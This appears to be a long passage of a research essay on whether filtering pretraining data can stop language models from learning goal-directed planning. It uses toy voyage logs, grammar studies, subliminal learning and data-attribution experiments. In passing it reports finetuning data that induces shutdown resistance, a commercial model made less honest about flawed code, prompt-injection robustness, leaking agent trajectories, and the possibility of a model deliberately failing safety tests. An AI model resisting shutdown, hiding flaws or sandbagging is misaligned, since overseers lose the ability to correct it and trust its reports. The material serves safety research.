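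The calculation assumes an ideal reader, and a model trained to predict the next token may extract much less information. The coin experiments in section 2 show that models can learn from accumulating evidence, but each coin flip carried at least five times as much information as one of the documents considered here.

### When importance depends on the other documents

In the voyage example, the log from A to C and the log from C to E are separate fragments. Number them 1 and 2, and let v(S) be 1 if the logs in a set S contain a complete route from A to E, and 0 if they don't. Then

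v({1, 2}) − v({2}) = 1

v({1}) − v({ }) = 0

Adding log 1 completes the route if log 2 is in the corpus and achieves nothing if it isn't. A classifier that reads only log 1 gives it the same score in both corpora, so the score can't be a correct measure of the log's importance in both. If a third log records another ship's voyage from A to C, then log 1 stops mattering again:

v({1, 2, 3}) − v({2, 3}) = 0

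This also affects how many documents have to be deleted. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 logs of voyages from A to C and five from C to E. Deleting the five breaks every route from A to E, but nothing in their text shows that they are the rarer kind, and in another corpus the numbers could be reversed. A filter that reads one document at a time can't count how many there are of each kind, so to be safe it has to delete both, which here means removing 1,005 documents instead of five.

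The blunt rule of deleting every document that mentions E works for any corpus of such logs, because a recorded route to E has to end in a log that names it. Filters for dangerous subjects work in roughly this way. They don't have to detect how facts about a pathogen fit together if they can remove nearly everything that discusses it. The small artificial world in section 2 was also a favourable case, because one recognisable type of statement linked the two groups of cities.

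Goal-directedness has no equivalent of E, because the developer wants to stop the model from working out how to reach any port a user might name, not just one particular port. Every port in the corpus is a possible destination.

When a signal is joint-only, a single document isn't enough to tell which conclusion it supports. In the puzzle from section 1, c is 1 because a + b is odd and a + b + c is even. If the second document said that a + b + c is odd, c would be 0. The statement about a and b never mentions c and can support either conclusion. A classifier could flag the second document because it mentions c, and deleting all such documents would protect the secret, as it would in the parity experiments of section 2. But this only works if the developer knows to look for c, and the rule of taking the option that leads to the goal might never be named in the corpus.

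### Filtering out a skill

The closest thing to a filter for a skill comes from research on grammar, where researchers can delete every example of a construction and test whether a model still learns it. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) did this with text from Wikipedia in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*. One of their filters removed the 18.5% of sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". They then tested whether a model trained on the rest preferred "doesn't" to "don't" in such sentences.

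The model could still learn from sentences like "She drew a sketch of lights", where the phrase belongs to the object, and from simpler sentences where a verb agrees with its subject. Across a wide range of constructions, removing the direct examples had little effect on the models' judgements. The researchers deliberately made the filters too broad because they preferred deleting harmless sentences to missing real examples.

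*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) reports a similar result for the unusual English pattern in "a beautiful five days". Related constructions helped models learn the pattern even though the training text contained no true examples of it.

This result is close to the strong claim, but it concerns grammar. A model learned a skill even though researchers had removed the documents (here, sentences) that show it from the training data. But the skill is small, and its parts occur in almost every paragraph of English.

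In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) then looked for the sentences responsible. They trained models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used influence functions (section 6) to rank every sentence by how much it supported each of 15 constructions. Direct examples typically made up 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and never more than 34.1%.

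The researchers then deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that were not direct examples, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained new models from scratch. Accuracy on the construction fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they deleted similar sentences at random. For the five constructions with enough direct examples to compare, deleting 60,000 direct examples reduced accuracy less. That comparison is biased toward the indirect evidence, because the researchers picked the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random.

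For a sentence such as "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", one of the useful sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". Both end in a reflexive pronoun that has to match the subject, but the second lacks the relative clause that makes the first difficult. Nobody looking for examples of the difficult construction would have flagged the second sentence.

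Shared vocabulary was a poor guide to which sentences were influential, and shared structure was more informative. When Dai and colleagues deleted the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test sentences, accuracy fell less than when they deleted the influential ones. A word list was enough to block dangerous biology, but it picks the wrong sentences for grammar. In the 11 constructions where the researchers could compare structure, the influential sentences met the structural conditions of the filter for direct examples at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

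A classifier might therefore learn to recognise some indirect evidence. But the researchers found this evidence by training a model on the full corpus and then identifying which sentences had affected its results on a particular test. A filter that reads one document at a time before training has no trained model to use and, for goal-directedness, no good test either. The models were also tiny, and the researchers didn't check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed.

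### Whether an imperfect filter could be enough

A filter doesn't need to remove all the evidence if removing the strongest sources leaves too little to learn from. This is a reasonable hope because demonstrations are probably the most concentrated source of goal-directedness, just as direct examples were overrepresented among the influential sentences in the grammar experiments. Developers seem to value demonstrations. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a training stage between pretraining and finetuning that uses over a million recorded trajectories of AI agents, about 39 billion tokens.

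A filter's effect depends on how many demonstrations and fragments the corpus contains, as well as how much evidence each carries. Suppose a demonstration carries 0.5 nats of useful evidence and a fragment carries 0.005. In a corpus with 1,000 demonstrations and a million fragments, the demonstrations hold 500 nats and the fragments hold 5,000, so deleting every demonstration removes only 9% of the evidence. If there were 100,000 demonstrations, deleting them would remove 91%. Nobody has measured the counts or the evidence per document for goal-directedness, and it isn't clear that one scale can capture both kinds of text. A demonstration may show how to combine pieces of knowledge, and even a very large number of fragments might not.

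The recipe with a million trajectories is also some evidence that demonstrations partly teach format. Its developers collected traces from more than ten kinds of agent software because traces from one kind transfer poorly to others. A model trained without such traces may be able to choose actions by a goal but lack the conventions for calling tools, which later training can supply.

Filtering might also help if a model needs a minimum amount of evidence before it learns a pattern. For example, a model might ignore the link between preparation and success until its documents contain 20 nats of evidence for it. The full set of 10,000 documents contains 50 nats, so the model would learn the link. If a filter keeps only 3,000 of them, about 15 nats remain and the model would not learn the link, even though an ideal reader would still be almost certain of it.

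Some of the evidence fits this idea. Lampinen and colleagues' agents (section 5) did poorly once their demonstrations covered too few patterns of influence. Dai and colleagues found that removing the influential sentences did the most damage to constructions the models had barely learned. In one case, a model that scored 82% on a construction with the word "only" lost 42 points more after this removal than after random deletions, so even an ability that seems well learned can depend on a small part of the corpus.

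But a threshold of this kind makes the filter depend on the size of the corpus. A developer who collects ten times as much text and filters it the same way ends up with 30,000 relevant documents and 150 nats. With medicine, filtering became more effective as models grew, but the researchers warn that this trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn from the few samples the filter misses.

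Removing only the offending passages from each document would discard less training data. That worked for medical terms, but in the experiment on agent trajectories in section 1, removing every adversarial action barely reduced the leaking, which stayed far above the original model's rate of 4.6%. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* does not establish whether the model picked up the leaking from the wording of the remaining steps or from their order. Discarding the whole trajectories would have been safer, but only if the filter could recognise them.

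### What removing each genre would cost

A filter that can't pick out the documents that matter within a genre can still remove the whole genre. Biographies are probably the easiest to recognise, because they list dates of birth, schools and careers. Without them, a model would learn little about individual people and less about history. Its training data would also contain far fewer statements of what people wanted, though users can supply goals themselves.

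Biographical text also appears outside biographies. Obituaries, court judgments and company websites describe what people did and what happened next. A document filter would have to delete a lot of unrelated material to remove most of these descriptions, as it would with the medical sentences in articles on other subjects.

The benefit of removing event reports is harder to predict, because they mostly supply separate fragments. Deleting the log of a voyage from C to E achieves nothing if a gazetteer also mentions that ships sail that route. A developer who removed every news report and ship's log would still have histories, letters and novels that describe many of the same events. The model would also be badly informed about the world, especially about recent years that no history book covers yet.

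Cause-effect text would be the most damaging to lose. "Salt lowers the freezing point of water" has no agent and no goal, but someone who wants to clear an icy road can use it. Filtering out such sentences would remove most of science, medicine and engineering, along with much of cooking and law. When researchers filtered out medicine, the unintended damage was mainly to biology, because the two subjects are closely related. Filtering out cause-effect text would do wider damage, because almost every useful subject involves cause and effect.

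Removing a genre from the training data could also make a model harder to control. In the medical experiments, the researchers later trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on the document-filtered corpus refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained on the corpus with medical tokens removed learned the distinction better than the model trained on unfiltered data. A model trained on very little text about human aims might similarly have trouble distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, though no known study has tested this.

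The published filters did little harm to model performance because they removed less than a tenth of a corpus, and much of the removed text was on one subject. They are a poor basis for predicting how much performance would drop if all biographies or all explanations were removed.

### Independent of a document but not ignorant

Deleting a document does guarantee something, but it is narrower than it sounds. Rosati and colleagues describe it with mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. Let H be a randomly drawn set of harmful documents and θ the weights of a model trained without any of them. If the safe documents are independent of H, and nothing else in training depends on it, then

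I(H; θ) = 0

The weights contain no information about which harmful documents the developer happened to delete, because a different set of them would have led to the same model. But as Rosati and colleagues point out, this doesn't measure everything the model knows about the harmful task, since the safe documents can also support that task.

Suppose a developer deletes one ship's log from the training data and keeps the rest. The trained model can't contain anything that only that log recorded, such as the date the ship reached C. It may still contain the route from A to E, because other logs cover the same legs.

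Even the guarantee of independence usually fails for real text, because the remaining documents were often written with knowledge of the deleted ones. For example, if a filter deletes a diary but keeps a biography that quotes it, the model can still learn part of the diary's contents.

A user can also supply the missing text in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the abstract of a relevant paper, their filtered models answered questions about it almost as well as the unfiltered one. The filter had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them. A model pretrained without demonstrations might likewise be able to plan once a user supplies a few worked examples. Such examples helped the language model in section 5, but it had been pretrained on ordinary text.

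## Checks on the whole corpus and on the trained model

Under US secrecy rules, a collection can be sensitive even when none of its parts is. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set out a uniform system for classifying national security information. A NASA regulation that cites the order as its authority, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1203.302* (2013), lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that no single item reveals and that meets the order's standards for classification. The Federation of American Scientists quotes much the same wording from an earlier order and reports that the US Navy told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations.

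If the route from A to E were secret, officials applying this rule could release the log from A to C or the log from C to E, but not both. One objection is that they should simply have classified one of the logs. That would work, but which log to classify depends on what is already public.

The officials also know which secret they are protecting, whereas a developer who wants to prevent goal-directedness doesn't know which associations would lead a model to learn it, and the corpus is too large for anyone to read.

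Deduplication, which compares documents with each other and removes copies, is already routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists it among the company's filtering methods, along with classification. Deduplication would remove reprints of the same obituary but leave two independent accounts of the same voyage.

### Evening out a statistic

In section 7's example, a successful person's early preparation appears in 55% of relevant documents if preparation helps and in 50% if it doesn't. Suppose 5,500 of 10,000 relevant documents have this feature. The developer can remove any 1,000 of the 5,500, because only the count matters, and leave 4,500 documents with the feature and 4,500 without it. This removes 10% of the relevant documents, while removing every document with the feature would remove 55%.

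However, an even split is not the same as no evidence. For a reader who knows the two percentages, the remaining documents carry

4,500 × ln(0.55/0.50) + 4,500 × ln(0.45/0.50) ≈ −45 nats

The minus sign means that the evidence now points the other way, so this reader would be practically certain that preparation doesn't help. To leave the reader undecided, the developer should remove only about 526 documents:

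4,974 × ln(0.55/0.50) + 4,500 × ln(0.45/0.50) ≈ 0 nats

The developer has to remove enough documents to hide the pattern without removing so many that the model learns something false. Finding the right number requires knowing how often the feature would appear in each case, which is hard with real biographies, though easy in an invented example.

The developer also has to know which statistic matters. Suppose the 10,000 documents are 5,000 biographies of doctors, of which 3,500 have the feature, and 5,000 biographies of merchants, of which 2,000 have it. Randomly removing 1,000 of the documents with the feature produces an even split overall, but about 66% of the remaining doctors' biographies still have it, compared with 35% of the merchants'. A model could still learn that preparation matters for doctors. The developer could balance each profession separately, but the pattern might survive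 among people from a particular country or century. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, and balancing one pair can unbalance another.

For goal-directedness, the statistic might be how often people who want something take a step that leads to it. In ordinary text they probably do so most of the time, so rebalancing would mean removing many documents. If a share p of the documents has a feature, and p is more than half, an even split requires removing a share 2p − 1 of all the documents. That is 10% when p is 55%, but 90% when p is 95%.

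### Cutting every route

Separate fragments require a different calculation because the developer needs to know whether any complete chain remains. Suppose each document in a corpus records one direct passage between two ports. The smallest number of documents a developer must delete to break every route from port A to port E equals the largest number of routes between them that share no document (Menger's theorem, 1927).

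If k routes share no document, each deletion can break at most one of them, so the developer needs at least k deletions. Less obviously, k well-chosen deletions are always enough if k is the largest possible number of such routes.

In section 7's corpus of 1,000 logs from A to C and five from C to E, at most five routes from A to E can avoid sharing a log, so deleting five logs is enough. If there are 1,000 logs from C to E as well, the minimum rises to 1,000 deletions and counting doesn't help. Deduplication lowers the minimum if many of the logs are copies, but independent accounts of the same passage still count separately.

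The theorem is exact only when each document supplies one link. Real documents often supply several, and then the minimum can be larger. Suppose three documents record the following passages:

| Document | Passages it records |
|---|---|
| 1 | A to P, A to Q |
| 2 | P to E, A to R |
| 3 | Q to E, R to E |

There are three routes from A to E, through P, Q and R. The developer must delete two documents to break all three, because deleting any one document leaves a route intact. The theorem's formula would give only one deletion, because any two routes share a document. Finding the smallest set of documents to delete is also much harder in general when documents supply several links.

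The analysis so far has assumed a fixed destination. Goal-directedness has no single destination to block (section 7), so the developer would have to stop the model from joining any two passages to reach a new port. With ten ports and one log for each passage from one port to another, the corpus has 90 logs. To rule out every new route, the developer would have to make each port appear only as a place of departure or only as a place of arrival. The most logs that can remain is 25, with five ports of each kind, so the developer would have to delete 65 of the 90, and the model would learn from the rest that ships leave half the ports and never return to them.

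Even this assumes that someone can list the links in every document. A ship's log states its links explicitly, but readers have to interpret how an ambition, a course of study and a career are linked. A model may also get from one port to another without a recorded link, for example by using an internal map like those in section 2.

### Reading a dataset as a whole

Rebalancing and cutting require the developer to specify in advance what to count. A more flexible check is to give a whole dataset to an expert or a language model and ask what a model trained on it would do. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They collected 6,575 finetuning datasets of about 150 prompts and responses each. Each dataset made a small language model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown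 or writing as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Many of the datasets read like ordinary training data. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model finetuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

To test whether people could foresee such effects, the experimenters showed 64 of the datasets to 25 machine learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. Participants saw ten examples by default and could open all 150. Excluding four participants who failed an attention check left 168 predictions.

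In 63% of trials, participants named a behaviour that the dataset produced. Since many datasets produced several of the eight behaviours, a random guess would have been right 50% of the time. A frontier language model was right in 86% of trials.

These figures probably overstate how well the language model did. When it didn't name the behaviour the researchers had assigned to a dataset, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets produced. Someone who gave that answer for every dataset, without reading any of them, would have scored about 67%, more than the experts did. Ye and colleagues suspect that finetuning on these datasets simply made a model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with disclaimers and stock refusals.

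The comparison is clearer when only the assigned behaviour counts as correct. By that measure, the experts were right 21% of the time and the language model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. So language models can extract information from a dataset that experts miss, although larger models were not always better at this. For 20% of the datasets in the full collection, none of three language models picked the assigned behaviour from the list of eight.

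Such predictions are worth making only if the effects come from the data rather than from quirks of one model. The researchers finetuned five other models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets had their effect on all five. Among datasets that none of the three language models had judged correctly, 53% did. The effects were often modest, though, and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the finetuning.

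These experiments all used finetuning rather than pretraining. A language model can read a dataset of 150 examples in one prompt, but it would have to read a trillion-token corpus in a million batches of a million tokens each, and it would never see fragments from different batches together. It could summarise each batch and compare the summaries, but a summary of ten thousand biographies is unlikely to keep a feature whose frequency differs by five percentage points. Finetuning also comes at the end of training, when a few examples can noticeably change a model's behaviour. The same 150 examples would have much less effect in the middle of pretraining. The experiments measured only tendencies in single responses and didn't test whether a model had become better at planning.

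### When the data came from a real product

Ye and colleagues describe how data meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, made it less honest. The data looked like ordinary training material unrelated to honesty, and the effect was discovered only after the model's release.

Anthropic left this training out of the next model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, honesty in agentic settings improved markedly; for example, the new model was much less likely than any earlier one to fail to report flawed code. But it was somewhat less robust in several agentic settings, including against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic's additional safeguards closed this gap in practice.

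The omitted training had also covered how to deal with adversarial agents, and the blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that leaving it out probably caused the loss of robustness. This is plausible but hard to confirm from outside, since the two models differ in other ways. If it's right, the same material taught a useful skill and a harmful tendency, and the company had to give up some of the skill to remove the tendency. A developer who removes the sources of goal-directedness can expect similar trade-offs.

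### Signals that no reader would notice

Sometimes reading the data more carefully doesn't help. In subliminal learning, a language model passes a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves an animal, such as wolves, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, then finetune a "student" model on the rest and ask for its favourite animal. Under some conditions, the student names wolves far more often than it did before finetuning.

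Those conditions are narrow. Nief and colleagues finetuned Qwen 2.5 7B with LoRA adapters (section 2) of different ranks. An adapter's rank controls how complicated a change it can make. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before finetuning, and afterward in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The best rank differed between animals, a preference for dolphins never transferred, and no preference transferred when the researchers updated all the model's weights.

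The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The student that reached 50.4% had seen Qwen's default system prompt during both finetuning and testing. When tested without a system prompt, the same student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. The researchers traced most of the effect to what the adapters did at the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

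Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. That may be too broad, since earlier researchers also found it in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has not disclosed how its finetuning service works. But pretraining updates all of a model's weights on highly varied text, and this evidence suggests the effect would be weak or absent under those conditions.

Subliminal learning also differs from the signals in biographies and logs. A patient reader could work out from enough biographies that preparation helps, but would find nothing about wolves in the number lists. The lists' effect depends on how a particular model responds to them during training. They are therefore a hard test for any check based on content, and a natural test for methods that directly measure the effect of each training example.

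### Filtering by influence

Developers can also use training data attribution (section 6) as a filter. Given a trained model and examples of the unwanted behaviour, the method ranks the training data by estimated influence on that behaviour. The developer then deletes the highest-ranked data and trains again.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* on three open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using three animals for each. They ranked the number lists with EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, and with two methods that need less compute.

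The ranking worked best for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a preference for dogs, where training on the top 30% of the lists was enough to reproduce the full effect. The preference fell quickly with lists lower in the ranking, eventually to below its level in the original model. The same method was much less effective for elephants on the same model. When the researchers ranked whole lists, the results were weak for the Llama model and close to zero for OLMo, except for dogs. They found no consistent explanation for these differences.

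Removing individual tokens was more reliable. EK-FAC separated influential from uninfluential tokens at least partly in all nine combinations of model and animal, while the methods that use less compute often failed. It makes sense that removing tokens works better than removing whole lists. If teachers with different favourite animals always choose their most likely next token, their number lists differ only at a few places, called divergence tokens, so a score for a whole list mixes these with many tokens that have no effect.

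Filtering directly by divergence tokens worked best overall, but it required teacher models with other favourite animals for comparison. A developer who doesn't know where a signal came from has no such comparison. Weckbecker and colleagues also had an easier task than a developer worried about goals, because "names dogs as its favourite animal" is a more precise target for attribution than "pursues goals".

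In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) hid 97 harmful examples among about 41,800 finetuning examples, and 65 in a second dataset of about the same size. Attribution from the model's harmful responses was inaccurate because those responses were imprecise targets. Most of the words in a long response are harmless and have their own influences. The researchers got better results by using a classifier and human reviewers to find a few of the harmful examples, then searching for others that affected the model in a similar way. This method found harmful examples more accurately than existing classifiers did, and models retrained without those examples were safer.

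That helps only when some of the documents responsible are easy to recognise. An account of a plan carried out over many steps would also be a long response, so attribution from it would suffer the same dilution. The quantity suggested in section 6, which compares the model's preference for port B under two destinations, avoids some of this dilution because it concerns a single word.

### Filtering by internal representation

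Another approach compares training examples with a behaviour's representation inside the network. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) applied it to OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers published the training data. One stage of its training used 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. After this stage, the model refused harmful requests but complied with some of them if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit.

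For each training pair d, the researchers ran both responses through the model as it was before this stage, and subtracted the average activations:

v(d) = average activation for the preferred response − average activation for the rejected response

This gives the direction in which the pair pushes the model. The researchers computed a direction for the flaw in the same way, using harmful responses and refusals to 150 test prompts. Each pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two directions, close to 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. They then removed the pairs with the highest scores and repeated the training stage.

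They compared this with random removal, a gradient-based method, and a language model that judged how toxic the responses in each pair were. The table shows how often the retrained models complied with 120 harmful requests that included a harmless instruction. Without removal, the rate was 7.6%.

| How Xiao and Aranguri chose the pairs to remove | 3,000 removed (%) | 12,000 removed (%) | 30,000 removed (%) |
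|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Internal direction | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Language model as judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Using the internal direction to choose which pairs to remove gave the best result. Removing 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced the rate by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced the rate by 78%, but it also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to 68.2%. Ranking all the pairs with the internal direction cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for the judge.

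The judge, a per-document classifier, reached 3.5% by removing only 3,000 pairs. In this case, reading each example separately was nearly as effective as looking inside the model, and it discarded less data. It worked because the pairs responsible were recognisable. In most of the highest-ranked ones, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The experiment is good evidence that internal directions can find the data behind a behaviour, but not that they can find a signal that no single document displays.

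The responses in the same work came from twenty language models, some of which were over-represented among the highest-ranked pairs. The researchers used a variant of their ranking to choose the four most over-represented models, and removing everything from those models cut the harmful rate by 85%. Filtering by source can therefore be useful, even when the filter doesn't judge individual documents.

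The researchers had also found the flaw without looking for it. They grouped ordinary user prompts and training pairs by how closely their directions matched, then read the groups. Some groups contained harmless changes, such as longer replies to greetings, and one contained harmful requests that the model had started to accept. This method partly removes the need to know in advance what to look for, but people still have to notice which groups matter. Nobody is known to have tried the method on pretraining, which has no preferred and rejected responses to subtract.

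### Measuring goal-directedness in the trained model

If the corpus can't be checked well enough, a developer can test the finished model. The grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues, cited in section 1, is an example of such a test. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid showing the walls, the model's position and a goal. The model moved one square at a time, and the researchers compared each move with the best moves found by a search algorithm.

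The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. On average, 97% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Every move was optimal on grids without obstacles, compared with 67% in the densest mazes. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the model pursued the goal weakly or had difficulty finding the way.

One way to separate them is to change the task without making it harder. The researchers rotated and mirrored the grids, and in one version swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance. The swap is closest to the test in section 1, since the model has to head for a different square on the same map.

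They also tested intermediate goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The drop from 100% to 17% shows that most of the key-fetching depended on the door, but without the second test, some of the attraction to keys would have been mistaken for planning.

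To investigate the wrong moves, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The network identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal with a faulty map. Some of this agreement is probably chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The researchers also found no simple way to change the model's moves by editing these activations, so it is unclear how far the model uses the reconstructed map.

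Another approach is to measure the model's abilities separately. Everitt and colleagues (2025), as described by Arghal and colleagues, define goal-directedness relative to what a model can do, and find that in language models it differs measurably from performance. A simple version for the voyages would first test the model on single legs. If it names the next port correctly 90% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it should complete a four-leg route about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A model that completes 60% of these routes is using nearly all of its knowledge to pursue the goal, while one that completes 20% is failing to use knowledge it has.

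### Reading a result back to the data

If a model pretrained without demonstrations passes such a test, the result doesn't identify the source of its goal-directed behaviour. The filter may have missed some demonstrations, or later training or a worked example in the prompt may have supplied them. To attribute the success to scattered biographies and reports, researchers would have to rule out these explanations, then train another model without the biographies and reports and check whether it lacks the ability.

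A failure is just as ambiguous. The model may lack knowledge that the filter removed along with the demonstrations (section 6), or it may have had an unlucky random seed (section 2). It may also have needed to write out its reasoning but been unable to during the test. Arghal and colleagues note that a model with hidden goals could fail a safety test on purpose if failing served those goals, although such a model would still be goal-directed.

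Failures are also weak evidence unless the test includes many trials. A model that fails at a task 300 times in a row could still have a true success rate of 1%. At that rate, with eight attempts per problem as in the example in section 4, reinforcement learning would find a success on about 8% of problems, which might be enough for it to start improving the model. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 failures in a row. A test can show that a model doesn't plan now with far fewer trials than it would need to show that further training wouldn't teach it to.
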